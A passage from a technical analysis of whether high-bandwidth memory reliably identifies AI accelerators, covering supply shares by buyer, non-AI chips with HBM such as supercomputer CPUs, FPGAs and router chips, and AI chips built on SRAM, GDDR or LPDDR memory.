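HBM is one of three scarce components that Epoch AI tracks. The others are TSMC's CoWoS packaging, which joins the processor to the memory, and leading-edge logic wafers, the silicon discs on which manufacturers make the most advanced processors. In 2025, the four designers used about 87% of CoWoS capacity but only about 10% of the logic wafers.

The figure for wafers is low because phones, personal computers and network equipment also need advanced processors. Apple alone probably uses more wafers from TSMC's 3-nanometre processes than all four AI designers combined, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's supply figures for 2025 total about 3.8 million leading-edge wafers worldwide, of which roughly 380,000 went to the four designers' accelerators. Someone who counted wafers without checking what was on them would therefore mostly be counting other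 products.

Epoch AI has also published figures of 11% and 12% for AI's share of logic wafers, using somewhat different methods. The comparison with HBM holds whichever figure is used. The share should rise as Nvidia moves to a 3-nanometre process with Rubin, but it would have to rise much further before wafers could separate AI from other production as well as HBM does.

The share of CoWoS that goes to AI is much closer to that of HBM, and the 87% may understate how closely CoWoS is tied to AI. Epoch AI compares HBM use with what memory makers sold, but compares CoWoS use with everything TSMC's packaging lines could have produced, so idle capacity lowers the CoWoS share. The four designers took 98–99% of capacity in late 2024 and early 2025, when packaging was scarce. Their share fell to 83–86% over the rest of 2025 as TSMC expanded its lines.

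An inspector who had to choose between HBM and CoWoS as a sign of an AI accelerator would still have a reason to prefer HBM, because Google and others are starting to use Intel's packaging instead of CoWoS.

HBM's advantage as a sign of AI accelerators applies only to finished stacks, not to memory production in general. TrendForce forecasts reported by 장 (2026), in *HBM4 가격, 내년 2배 껑충…삼성·SK AI 메모리 사업 '청신호'*, put HBM at about 23% of the three leading makers' DRAM wafers in 2026 and nearly 30% in 2027. Its share of DRAM bits is smaller, because HBM needs three to four times as many wafers as ordinary DRAM for the same capacity. Silicon Almanac cites a TrendForce forecast of only 9% by the end of 2026.

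### Estimates for 2026

As of late November 2026, Epoch AI's data ran only through 2025, according to its *AI chip components documentation*. TrendForce has the best available figures for 2026, but the ones it has published cover only some buyers.

이 (2026) reports in *韓, 향후 5년 메모리 최강국 유지…엔비디아, HBM 독주 흔들* that TrendForce expects Nvidia's share of HBM to fall from 66% in 2025 to 58% in 2026. Nvidia's share is expected to fall because Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are using more of their own AI chips. The drop is therefore little indication of AI's total share, since the memory is moving from Nvidia's accelerators to other companies' accelerators.

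According to TrendForce figures reported by Sean (2026) in *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*, Google's share of HBM is 22% in 2026 and will rise to 31% in 2027, while Nvidia's will fall further to 42%. That gives the two companies a combined share of about 80% in 2026 and 73% in 2027. Other buyers include AMD, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and the Chinese designers, so AI's total share could stay the same or grow even as the combined share of the two largest buyers falls.

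AI growth is probably shrinking the non-AI share. In October 2025, TrendForce (2025) forecast that HBM use would grow by more than 70% in 2026, mainly because of new AI chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Non-AI chips almost certainly accounted for less than the full 10% remainder in 2025. Even if they had accounted for all of it, their share would fall to about 6% if their use stayed constant while the total grew by 70%.

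Counterpoint Research's *HBM Demand for AI Server Compute ASICs to Grow 35x by 2028* (2026) forecasts a 35-fold increase in custom AI chips' use of HBM between 2024 and 2028, measured in bits. The forecast includes Meta's and Microsoft's chips, which Epoch AI leaves in the remainder.

### Shares by value, by gigabyte and by stack

Epoch AI measures HBM in dollars, but an inspector would count stacks. The two measures can give quite different shares because newer stacks hold more memory and cost more per gigabyte.

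According to TrendForce's figures for 2026, as reported by Sean, HBM costs an average of $1.67 per gigabit (an eighth of a gigabyte), while HBM4 costs at least $2.05 and makes up 31% of shipments. If TrendForce counts shipments in gigabits, HBM4's higher price gives it at least 38% of the market by value.

Differences in capacity can have a larger effect. Suppose that an AI company buys 800 HBM4 stacks of 36 GB each at $16.40 per gigabyte, and a maker of other chips buys 200 older HBM2E stacks of 16 GB each at $12 per gigabyte. The purchases are invented, but the prices and capacities are realistic.

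| Measure | AI company | Other company | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacks | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| Gigabytes | 28,800 | 3,200 | 90% |
| Value | $472,000 | $38,000 | 92% |

If non-AI chips tend to use older and smaller stacks, Epoch AI's 90% share by value would be lower if counted by stack. An inspector would then find non-AI chips more often than they would expect from the dollar figures. Chinese AI chips with older memory would likewise make the four US designers' share lower by stack than by value.

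The choice of measure may also explain why TrendForce's estimate of Nvidia's share of HBM in 2025 appears as both 68% and 66%. Epoch AI describes the 68% as a share of value, while TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026) divides HBM among customers by bits. The 66% could be a share of bits, though TrendForce may instead have revised its estimate.

These differences will matter more as stacks change. Wang (2026) reports in *Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight* that Nvidia has asked Samsung and SK Hynix for a larger share of HBM4 stacks with eight memory dies instead of twelve. With 3 GB dies, this cuts a stack's capacity from 36 GB to 24 GB. The price falls by a smaller percentage because each stack still needs a base die. TrendForce expects the smaller stacks to cost 10–20% more per gigabyte, according to 박 (2026) in *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토*.

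A Rubin GPU has eight stacks of memory with either the larger or the smaller type. Changing all eight to the smaller type would cut its memory by a third, from 288 GB to 192 GB, and the cost of that memory by 20–27%. Someone estimating the number of accelerators from gigabytes or dollars could mistake this for a fall in that number, but a count of stacks would not change.

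## CPUs, FPGAs and network chips that carry high-bandwidth memory

A small share of HBM goes into false positives, chips that carry it but aren't AI accelerators. Most of that share goes into processors for scientific simulation, FPGAs (chips whose logic circuits the user can reconfigure after manufacture) and chips for internet routers.

### Processors for scientific simulation

A weather forecast, or a simulation of air flowing around a car, divides space into millions of small cells. The computer stores a few numbers for each cell, such as pressure and wind speed. In each short time step, it recalculates every cell from its own values and those of its neighbours. The arithmetic for one cell is short, but the grid is far too large for the cache, the fast memory on the processor die, so the processor has to fetch every cell from memory and write it back in every step.

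Microsoft ran a test of this kind on its Azure HBv5 machines, which use CPUs with HBM. The program, Palabos, simulated a fluid in a cube with 1,001 cells on each side, or about a billion cells in total. Programs like this commonly store 19 numbers of 8 bytes for each cell and do roughly 250 operations per cell in each step. With those typical values, one step requires:

- 304 GB of memory traffic, since the processor reads and writes 152 bytes for each cell
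- 250 billion arithmetic operations.

At HBv5's measured bandwidth of 6.6 TB/s, moving the data takes 46 milliseconds. The machine's 368 cores can do at most about 20 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so the arithmetic takes only 12 milliseconds. A server with a ninth of the bandwidth would need more than 400 milliseconds to move the same data, and its cores would be idle most of the time. Memory bandwidth also limits how fast a language model can generate text.

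*Performance and Scalability of Azure HBv5-series Virtual Machines* (Rastegari, Kovouri and colleagues, 2025) compares HBv5 with HBv4, Microsoft's previous machine for the same work, which has 176 cores and ordinary DDR5 memory.

| Program | What it simulates | Speed relative to HBv4 | Cost per job relative to HBv4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFOAM | Air flow around a motorbike | 4.8× | 57% |
| Palabos | Fluid in a cube | 4.4× | 62% |
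| Ansys Fluent | Air flow around a racing car | 3.4× | 81% |
| Star-CCM+ | Air flow around an SUV | 3.4× | 81% |
| WRF | Weather over the United States | 3.3× | 84% |
| Devito | Sound waves in rock | 2.8× | 100% |
| NAMD | Molecules | 2.2× | 126% |

In every row, the speed multiplied by the relative cost is about 2.75, because an hour on HBv5 costs about 2.75 times as much as an hour on the older machine. A program therefore has to run more than about 2.75 times as fast on HBv5 to save money. NAMD doesn't speed up that much. It calculates the forces between each atom and many nearby atoms, so it does a lot of arithmetic on data already in the cache. Its speed grew by about as much as the number of cores. Rastegari and colleagues suggest running it on a GPU instead.

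HBv5 has twice as many cores as HBv4 as well as faster memory, so HBM accounts for only part of the speedup. Microsoft, which sells these machines, also chose the test programs because they depend on memory. Still, the gap between OpenFOAM and NAMD is good evidence that bandwidth matters much more for some simulations than for others. Microsoft considers memory the main bottleneck for many of its simulation customers.

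Each HBv5 machine contains four custom AMD EPYC processors that only Microsoft can buy. The machine has no ordinary DRAM, according to Lockwood's *Azure HBv5*. Customers can use 432 GB of HBM, and Microsoft lists no GPUs or other accelerators in the machine.

Fujitsu's A64FX, an earlier CPU for simulations, also relies entirely on HBM. Fujitsu designed it for Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that was the world's fastest when it opened in 2020. According to Fujitsu, each A64FX has four HBM2 stacks, which together hold 32 GB and provide 1,024 GB/s of bandwidth.

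Intel's Xeon Max CPU has four HBM2E stacks totaling 64 GB, and its owner can add DDR5 modules. The HBM can serve as the only memory, as a cache for the DDR5, or as a separate pool that programs use directly. Tom's Hardware's *Intel Fires Up Xeon Max CPUs, GPUs To Rival AMD, Nvidia* gives the HBM's bandwidth as about 1 TB/s, compared with 307 GB/s for a similar processor that uses only DDR5. Intel specifies a data rate of 3.2 gigabits per second per line, which would allow a theoretical peak of 1.6 TB/s, but 1 TB/s is probably closer to what the cores can use. Early buyers included Los Alamos National Laboratory and Kyoto University, according to CDRinfo.

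NEC's SX-Aurora is a vector processor on a plug-in card. It applies one instruction to a long row of numbers at once. The third generation has 96 GB of HBM2E with a bandwidth of 2.45 TB/s (*Performance Evaluation of a Next-Generation SX-Aurora TSUBASA Vector Supercomputer*, 2023). Germany's national weather service chose an earlier version, according to WikiChip Fuse's *NEC Refreshes SX-Aurora Vector Engine, Outlines Roadmap*.

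These processors have much less arithmetic power for their bandwidth than AI accelerators do. The NEC card can do two 64-bit operations for each byte it reads, and the A64FX can do about three. Neural networks usually use 16-bit numbers, and at that precision the A64FX can do 13 operations per byte, compared with about 206 for Nvidia's H200.

### FPGAs

An FPGA contains a large grid of small logic blocks and programmable wiring. The user loads a design that connects the blocks into a circuit, and can later load a different one. FPGAs suit products that sell in small numbers, such as radar systems or test instruments, because designing a custom chip for them would cost too much.

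An FPGA can process data in many parallel circuits, but it has little memory of its own. AMD's Alveo V80, an FPGA on a plug-in card for servers, has about 84 MB in its two main types of on-die memory. AMD adds two 16 GB stacks of HBM2E with a combined peak bandwidth of 820 GB/s. The card can receive 800 gigabits, or 100 GB, of network data per second. Storing that data and reading it back takes 200 GB/s, about as much as four DDR5 modules provide. This uses only a quarter of the card's HBM bandwidth and leaves the rest for work such as searching the data. AMD also markets the V80 for financial computing and storage.

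Xilinx, which AMD later bought, launched its first FPGAs with HBM in 2018. The Virtex UltraScale+ HBM series has one or two stacks. AMD's *Designing with HBM Devices* describes models with 4 GB per stack, and Avnet's *AMD HBM FPGA VU45P VU47P Virtex UltraScale+* describes newer ones with a total of up to 16 GB and 460 GB/s. Avnet calls the memory HBM2, while some news reports call it first-generation HBM. Avnet must be right, because two first-generation stacks could deliver at most 256 GB/s.

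The next series was Versal HBM, whose chips are also used in the V80. Xilinx claimed that Versal HBM had eight times the bandwidth of a DDR5 design and used 63% less power. It aimed the chips at data centres, wired networks, test equipment, aerospace and defence.

Intel and its former FPGA division Altera have made similar products. The Stratix 10 MX has up to 16 GB of HBM2 and a peak bandwidth of 512 GB/s. The newer Agilex 7 M-Series has up to 32 GB of HBM2E and 820 GB/s, the same as Versal HBM.

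### Router chips and deep packet buffers

A router receives packets of data and sends each one out on the right link. If packets arrive for a link faster than it can carry them, the router must store or drop some. The sender has to transmit a dropped packet again, and most internet traffic slows down when a sender notices a loss. Router makers therefore add a packet buffer, where packets wait until the link is free. A deep buffer can hold packets for tens of milliseconds.

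The traditional rule for its size is:

buffer size = capacity of the links × round-trip time

The round-trip time is how long a packet and its acknowledgement take to travel between sender and receiver. It matters because a sender needs about that long to notice congestion and slow down. APNIC's *Sizing router buffers* (2023), written by an engineer at the router maker Juniper, puts it at 40 milliseconds between New York and San Francisco for the fibre alone. At 100 milliseconds, a router chip that handles 14.4 terabits per second would need 1.44 terabits of storage, or 180 GB. (The article gives 144 GB, apparently because of a slip in converting bits to bytes.)

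Memory on the processor die can hold far less than that. APNIC estimates that 256 MB would take up 15–20% of the largest die a 3-nanometre process can make. Traffic arriving at 14.4 terabits per second would fill that memory in about 0.14 milliseconds.

A Stanford paper from 2004 found that a router carrying many independent streams of data needs only the traditional buffer size divided by the square root of the number of long-lived streams. With 10,000 streams, 180 GB would fall to 1.8 GB. Router makers were slow to rely on this result because the number of streams keeps changing. Even 1.8 GB is about seven times the on-die memory in APNIC's example.

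HBM has enough capacity, but not enough bandwidth for every packet. APNIC calculates that sending all the traffic through HBM would take six HBM3 stacks on a 14.4-terabit chip. There is no room for that many because the network connections occupy most of the die's edge. Designers instead combine the two kinds of memory:

1. The chip keeps packets in on-die memory while their queue is short.
2. When a queue grows past a set length, the chip sends new packets for it to HBM.
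3. When the queue shrinks again, new packets stay on the die.

APNIC estimates that a single 24 GB stack is enough for a 10-terabit router if no more than a quarter of the traffic is congested at once. Router chips can therefore work with few stacks for their size. Cisco's *Converged Web Scale Switching and Routing Becomes a Reality* (2020) describes this method in the company's Q200 chip, which handles 12.8 terabits per second and has 8 GB of HBM.

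Broadcom sells router chips to equipment makers. Its Jericho 2, which entered production in 2019, had 8 GB of HBM, according to The Next Platform's *Broadcom Stretches Switching Across Datacenters With Jericho 4*. Broadcom has not disclosed how much HBM Jericho 4 has, but GIXtools' *Broadcom expands AI networking portfolio with Jericho4 Ethernet fabric router* reports that it can hold up to 160 times as much traffic as the on-die memory.

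Jericho 4 connects AI data centres that can be more than 100 kilometres apart. AI clusters often use a network protocol that works badly if any packets are lost, so a congested router has to signal the sender to pause. Over 100 kilometres of fibre, the signal takes about half a millisecond to reach the sender, and packets already on their way keep arriving for another half a millisecond. At 51.2 terabits per second, about 6.4 GB arrives in that millisecond, and the router has to store all of it if its outgoing links are blocked. All About Circuits reports that Broadcom uses HBM buffers for this purpose. Cisco (2025) says its P200, which has the same capacity and also carries HBM, serves the same market.

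Juniper's Express 5 network chip uses HBM to store packets, up to 16 million routes that tell the router where to send them, and up to 8 million traffic counters (Juniper, *Express 5 Overview*, 2024). The largest version has 118 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion on Nvidia's H100. Wu (2022), in *Juniper's Express 5*, lists other versions that use the same processor dies but have no HBM. An inspector who found HBM interfaces on one of these dies could therefore be looking at a chip that isn't an AI accelerator and won't be given any HBM.

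### Specifications and availability

The figures in the table are per chip and come mainly from the makers' documents. The capacity and bandwidth given for the EPYC processor are a quarter of those of an HBv5 machine. The Xeon Max bandwidth is the theoretical peak.

| Chip | HBM generation | Stacks | Capacity (GB) | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Still sold in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujitsu A64FX | HBM2 | 4 | 32 | 1,024 | Unclear |
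| Intel Xeon Max | HBM2E | 4 | 64 | 1,638 | Unclear |
| AMD EPYC 9V64H | HBM3 | Probably 8 | 108 usable | 1,650 measured | Only for rent, in Azure |
| NEC SX-Aurora, third generation | HBM2E | 6 | 96 | 2,450 | Unclear |
| AMD Virtex UltraScale+ HBM | HBM2 | 1–2 | Up to 16 | 460 | Unclear |
| AMD Versal HBM | HBM2E | 2 | 32 | 820 | Last orders in June |
| AMD Alveo V80 (card) | HBM2E | 2 | 32 | 820 | Listed in June |
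| Intel Stratix 10 MX | HBM2 | 2 | 16 | 512 | Earlier orders only |
| Altera Agilex 7 M-Series | HBM2E | 2 | 32 | 820 | Probably |
| Broadcom Jericho 4 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Yes, if production began on schedule |
| Cisco Q200 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 8 | Not disclosed | Unclear |
| Cisco P200 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Yes |
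| Juniper Express 5, largest version | HBM2E | Probably 4 | 32 for packets | Not disclosed | Yes |

The Express 5 capacity comes from heise online's *HPE Juniper Networking introduces new PTX routers for AI data centers*, which describes a router built around one of these chips.

Availability is less certain for some FPGAs than for others. AMD listed the V80 at $9,495 in June 2026, with a delivery time of ten weeks. But it was about to stop taking orders for the card's chip, and its *Product Discontinuation Notice for Alveo and Other Accelerator Cards* (2026) had announced the end of some cards in April. The older Alveo U50 card, which has 8 GB of HBM2, was still available in September, although Mouser's *Accelerator Cards* showed only three in stock. For the Agilex 7 M-Series, Altera's *Product Discontinuance Notification PDN2513* (2025) discontinued an early development kit but named a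 successor, which suggests the chip remains on sale.

Consumer graphics cards no longer use high-bandwidth memory. AMD used it in its Fiji cards in 2015, then used HBM2 in its Vega cards in 2017 and the Radeon VII in 2019. The Radeon VII had four stacks, with a total capacity of 16 GB and a bandwidth of about 1 TB/s. AMD's next gaming cards returned to GDDR memory, which was cheaper and fast enough for games.

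### Whether scarcity is driving other users away

AMD's FPGAs are the clearest example of a product losing its HBM because of AI. AMD issued its *Product Discontinuation Notice for Versal HBM Adaptive SoCs* in September 2025, barely two years after production began. According to ServeTheHome's *AMD Pivots From HBM to LPDDR5X For New Versal Premium Gen 2*, AMD lacked HBM2E because all three memory makers were moving their production lines to newer generations to meet AI demand. AMD accepted final orders until June 30, 2026, while materials lasted.

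The same day, AMD (2026) announced a new FPGA series with in-package LPDDR5X, a type of memory common in phones and laptops. It offers the same 32 GB as Versal HBM, but its bandwidth is 288 GB/s, about 65% less. ServeTheHome expects mass production to begin in the third quarter of 2027, more than a year after the last orders for Versal HBM. Customers who need more than 288 GB/s will have to buy from Altera, redesign their product or use another kind of chip.

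In its announcement, AMD puts more weight on how long it can supply the chips. Customers expect to buy the same FPGA for 15 years or more, while memory makers replace each generation of HBM after a few years. In 2024, AMD promised to supply its UltraScale+ FPGAs until 2045, but Avnet's *AMD Product & Solution Highlights* (2024) notes that the promise excluded models with HBM. AI demand shortened the life of Versal HBM, which would probably have been short anyway.

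Intel's withdrawal is weaker evidence. In September 2023, Intel announced that it would discontinue its 16 GB Stratix 10 MX and NX chips, with final orders by March 2024 and deliveries until March 2029 (Intel, 2023). It offered no replacement and gave no reason. Altera's *PDN2412 Discontinuance of Selected Stratix 10 MX/NX/DX Devices* (2024) discontinued more models a year later.

CPU makers are also moving away from HBM. Intel's Xeon 6 uses a faster type of DDR5 module and reaches about 845 GB/s, close to the 1 TB/s that Tom's Hardware gives for Xeon Max. Fujitsu's next server CPU, MONAKA, due in 2027, also uses DDR5. Both companies chose DDR5 before memory prices jumped in 2026, so scarcity may not be the reason. Japan's planned successor to Fugaku will combine Fujitsu CPUs with Nvidia GPUs, so any HBM on the GPUs will count as memory on an AI accelerator.

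Router makers are keeping HBM. Jericho 4 and the P200, both recent designs, use it. A package with 288 GB/s of LPDDR5X would have only about a third of the bandwidth of one HBM3 stack. The chips' makers can probably also afford to pay more for memory because AI data centres are major customers. Express 5 is harder to supply because it needs HBM2E, the generation that AMD could no longer obtain. HPE, which now owns Juniper, nevertheless chose the chip for a new series of routers, according to Techzine's *HPE shakes AI network foundation with Juniper PTX12000 series*. HPE presumably has a stock of HBM2E or a long-term supply agreement.

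FPGAs and CPUs with HBM are becoming rarer, so router chips will probably make up a larger share of the false positives over the next few years.

### How many stacks these chips use

Fugaku is the largest known use of HBM outside AI accelerators. According to RIKEN's *About Fugaku*, it has 158,976 nodes with one CPU each. At four HBM stacks per CPU, that makes 635,904 stacks. Aurora, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, has 10,624 nodes, each with two Xeon Max CPUs and six Intel GPUs.

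| Machine | Chips | Stacks per chip | Total stacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugaku, CPUs | 158,976 | 4 | 635,904 |
| Aurora, CPUs | 21,248 | 4 | 84,992 |
| AOBA-S (Tohoku University), NEC vector processors | 4,032 | 6 | 24,192 |
| All three | 184,256 | – | 745,088 |

Memory makers don't publish their output in stacks, but it can be roughly estimated from sales. At $12 per gigabyte, the $35 billion that buyers spent on HBM in 2025 would pay for 2.9 billion GB. If the average stack held 24 to 36 GB, that would be roughly 80 to 120 million stacks. The three machines together would account for 0.6–0.9% of them. Even if actual output were half this estimate, their share would be under 2%.

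Nvidia's Rubin GPUs use at least 576,000 stacks of high-bandwidth memory a month, based on more than 1,000 racks a month, 72 GPUs per rack and eight stacks per GPU. In about six weeks, they use as many stacks as Fugaku, Aurora's CPUs and AOBA-S combined.

These supercomputers were also one-time purchases. Fujitsu built Fugaku mainly in 2019 and 2020, when the world produced far less HBM. An inspector using HBM to identify AI accelerators at that time would have found false positives much more often.

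FPGA makers don't publish how many chips with HBM they sell, but their revenue limits the number. AMD would have to sell 500,000 V80 cards a year, worth $4.7 billion at list price, to use one million stacks, or about 1% of HBM output. The AMD division that sells FPGAs had revenue of about $3.6 billion in 2024, most of it from chips without HBM.

Router chips are harder to limit this way because their numbers grow with the number of AI data centres. Juniper describes an AI cluster network with 9,216 ports, built from eight large routers with 32 Express 5 chips each. If each port serves one accelerator with eight HBM stacks, the accelerators would have 73,728 stacks in total. If each of the 256 router chips has two to four stacks, the routers would have 512 to 1,024, or roughly 1% as many. Many AI clusters instead use switches without HBM, which would make the proportion smaller.

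Together, these estimates suggest that clearly non-AI chips use at most a few percent of HBM stacks. The largest gap in the data is router chip sales, which Broadcom, Cisco and HPE don't report separately.

### Borderline cases

The count is much higher if it includes GPUs that governments buy for science. Aurora's 63,744 GPUs carry eight stacks each, or about 510,000 in total, six times as many as its CPUs carry. El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that mainly simulates nuclear weapons, has 44,544 AMD MI300A chips. Each chip combines CPU cores and a GPU in one package with eight stacks, and together they add another 356,000.

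The MI300A can do about 980 trillion 16-bit operations per second, nearly as many as the H200. Its owner could use it to train neural networks without changing the hardware, so it makes sense to count it as an AI accelerator, whatever its owner says it is for. But the count then includes many chips that rarely or never run AI.

AMD's EPYC processor for Azure has high-bandwidth memory but is not an AI accelerator. heise online's *Cloud server with extremely fast RAM* describes it as a version of the MI300A with more CPU cores instead of the GPU. The memory stacks look alike, so an inspector would have to examine the processor dies to tell the two chips apart.

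CPUs can also run neural networks. Xeon Max has special instructions for the matrix arithmetic involved, and researchers trained Fugaku-LLM, a language model with 13 billion weights, on 13,824 of Fugaku's nodes. But CPUs provide little AI computing power for the amount of HBM they use. All of Fugaku's CPUs together can do about 2.1 million trillion 16-bit operations per second, about as many as 2,200 H200s. Those H200s would have only about 13,000 stacks, compared with Fugaku's 636,000. An inspector who assumed that Fugaku's stacks belonged to H200s would overestimate its AI capability nearly 50-fold.

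FPGAs are borderline because their purpose depends on the design the user loads. CDW's *Xilinx Alveo U50 Data Center Accelerator Card* lists machine learning, finance and data search among the card's uses. A V80 could hold a model with 7 billion weights at 8 bits each. Its memory bandwidth would limit it to 117 tokens per second for one user, compared with 686 on an H200. That is fast enough to be useful, but the V80 is a general-purpose product, so it doesn't count as an AI accelerator under the definition used here. Intel's Stratix 10 NX comes closer to qualifying because Intel replaced some of the standard arithmetic blocks with ones designed for neural networks.

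## AI accelerators that use other kinds of memory

Some AI accelerators, including some that Nvidia sells, don't use HBM and are therefore false negatives. Their designers instead use SRAM on the processor die, the GDDR memory of graphics cards, the low-power memory (LPDDR) common in phones, or stacked DRAM of their own design.

A chip's memory bandwidth divided by its memory capacity is the number of times per second it can read its entire memory. If a language model fills the memory and uses all its weights for every token, the chip can generate at most that many tokens per second for one user.

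The figures below come mainly from the chips' makers.

| Chip | Memory | Capacity (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Full reads per second | Main intended work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin (for comparison) | HBM4 | 288 | 19.2 | 67 | Training, reading prompts, producing output |
| Groq 3 LPU | SRAM | 0.5 | 150 | 300,000 | Producing output |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | SRAM | 44 | 21,000 | 477,000 | Producing output, training |
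| Nvidia RTX Pro 6000, server version | GDDR7 | 96 | 1.6 | 17 | Running models, graphics |
| Nvidia L40S | GDDR6 | 48 | 0.86 | 18 | Running models, graphics |
| Nvidia Rubin CPX, 2025 design | GDDR7 | 128 | About 2 (estimate) | 16 | Reading prompts |
| Qualcomm AI200 (card) | LPDDR | 768 | Not disclosed | – | Running models |
| Intel Crescent Island | LPDDR5X | 160 | Not disclosed | – | Running models |
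| Meta MTIA, second generation | LPDDR5 | 128 | 0.2 | 1.6 | Recommending posts and ads |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | Huawei HiBL | 128 | 1.6 | 13 | Reading prompts, recommendations |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Huawei HiZQ | 144 | 4 | 28 | Producing output, training |

### SRAM on the processor die

An SRAM cell usually stores one bit in six transistors, while a DRAM cell needs only one transistor and a capacitor. SRAM is extremely fast because it doesn't need refreshing and designers can put it right next to the arithmetic circuits, with many short wires between them. But its large cells take up space on the die that could otherwise hold more arithmetic circuits.

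Groq built its language processing units (LPUs) around SRAM. The first LPU had 230 MB of it. Nvidia later paid Groq $20 billion to license its technology and hired most of its staff, according to *Nvidia – The Inference Kingdom Expands* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2026). Nvidia now sells Groq's third-generation chip as the Groq 3 LPU. According to Nvidia, it has 500 MB of SRAM with a bandwidth of 150 TB/s. Its memory has nearly eight times the bandwidth of a Rubin GPU's, but less than a five-hundredth of the capacity.

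The SRAM also leaves little room for arithmetic circuits. The LPU's die is close to the largest that chipmaking machines can print, yet it does only about 1.2 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, compared with about 2 quadrillion for the older H200.

The small capacity matters for large models such as Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with one trillion weights that Nvidia uses in its projections for the LPU. At 8 bits per weight, the model takes up 1,000 GB.

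| | Groq 3 LPU | Nvidia Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Memory per chip | 0.5 GB | 288 GB |
| Chips needed to hold the weights | 2,000 | 4 |
| Combined bandwidth | 300,000 TB/s | 76.8 TB/s |
| Time to read all the weights once | 0.0033 milliseconds | 13 milliseconds |

The LPUs have about 3,900 times the combined bandwidth, but that requires 500 times as many chips. They would fill almost eight of Nvidia's LPX racks, which hold 256 LPUs each.

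A single user would get only part of this speed. If each chip holds a different part of the model's layers, every token has to pass through all 2,000 chips in turn. Each chip takes 3.3 microseconds to read its weights, so the total is 6.7 milliseconds, only about twice as fast as the four Rubin GPUs. To go faster, several LPUs have to work on the same layer at once, and they then lose time exchanging results. (Kimi K2.5 uses only some of its weights for each token, so both systems would be faster in practice.)

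The 2,000 LPUs would also have no SRAM left for the key-value cache (the stored data about earlier text). The four Rubin GPUs would have 152 GB to spare. Patel and colleagues conclude that LPUs on their own are very fast but too expensive for serving large numbers of users. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Expands Product Portfolio to Address AI Training and Inference* (2026) likewise notes that LPUs alone don't have enough memory for the largest models and their caches. Nvidia therefore combines the two kinds of chip:

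1. Rubin GPUs read the prompt and build the cache.
2. For each new token, the GPUs do the attention calculations, which draw on the cache.
3. The GPUs send the results to the LPUs, which hold the weights for most of the remaining calculations.
4. The LPUs send their results back, and the two kinds of chip repeat the exchange for every layer of the model.

LPUs can also run a small draft model that guesses several tokens ahead. The GPUs then check all the guesses together, which takes little longer than producing one token. A draft model can take up tens of gigabytes, so the racks also contain ordinary DDR5 memory.

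ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026) reports that adding LPUs can raise output up to fivefold when each user needs very fast answers. GPUs remain more efficient when only total output matters, so most LPUs will probably work alongside GPUs with HBM. An inspector who missed the LPUs would still find those GPUs but underestimate how fast the whole system could run.

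The LPU was in full production by August 2026, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production*. Forecasts of its volume vary widely. In April, TrendForce's *Rubin Faces Delay Risks Amid Ongoing Supply Chain Adjustments* (2026) forecast demand for several hundred thousand LPUs in 2026 and about twice as many in 2027. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s 35x AI Inferencing Leap Arrives Early* later cited supply-chain reports of 1.5 million in 2026 and 2.5 million in 2027. The analyst Kuo similarly forecast 4 to 5 million over the two years, according to Deep News' *Ming-Chi Kuo*.

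Together, 1.5 million LPUs would do 8-bit arithmetic as fast as about 900,000 H200s. None would show up in HBM shipments or at a plant that joins processors to HBM. Samsung makes the LPU as a single die that needs no advanced packaging, so an inspector would have to look for it at Samsung's chip factories.

The American company Cerebras fits more SRAM on one chip by making the chip much larger. Other manufacturers cut a wafer into dozens of dies, but Cerebras keeps most of it as one square. Its WSE-3 chip is 21.5 centimetres on each side, with an area of 46,225 square millimetres (Cerebras, *Prospectus*, 2026). It has 44 GB of SRAM (SiliconANGLE, 2026), with a bandwidth of 21,000 TB/s (Burke, *Cerebras S-1 Teardown*, 2026). Holding the same trillion-weight model would take 23 of these chips.

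Cerebras had revenue of $510 million in 2025, about 1.5% of global spending on HBM alone that year. But OpenAI has since agreed to buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity from Cerebras for about $20 billion. One WSE-3 system draws roughly 25 kilowatts, so that is enough for at most 30,000 systems, which would contain about as much processor silicon as 870,000 of Nvidia's B200 GPUs. Any count based on HBM would miss this much silicon, but an inspector could easily identify the chips, since no other commercial chip is the size of a dinner plate.

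### Graphics memory

GDDR chips sit on the circuit board around the processor's package. They have far fewer data lines than HBM but send more bits per second over each. The server version of Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 has 512 lines, compared with 16,384 for Rubin's eight HBM4 stacks. Each of the 512 lines carries about 25 gigabits per second, for a total of 1.6 TB/s. GDDR costs less per gigabyte than HBM, and a processor that uses it needs neither an interposer nor scarce packaging capacity.

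The disadvantage is slow output. Eleven RTX Pro 6000 cards could hold the trillion-weight model, but their combined bandwidth of 17.6 TB/s is less than that of a single Rubin GPU. They would take 57 milliseconds to read all the weights, compared with 13 for the four Rubin GPUs. The older L40S has 48 GB of GDDR6 and 864 GB/s of bandwidth, so holding the model would require 21 cards, which would read the weights in about the same time as the eleven RTX Pro 6000s.

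TrendForce's *Strong Demand from CSPs and Sovereign Cloud to Drive Over 20% Growth* (2025) found that high-end AI chips rely on HBM, while mid-range ones mainly use graphics memory. In April 2026, TrendForce expected mid-range and low-end products, including the RTX Pro 6000 and the smaller RTX Pro 4500, to make up more than 32% of Nvidia's shipments that year. Checking for HBM could therefore miss almost a third of Nvidia's AI chips by number.

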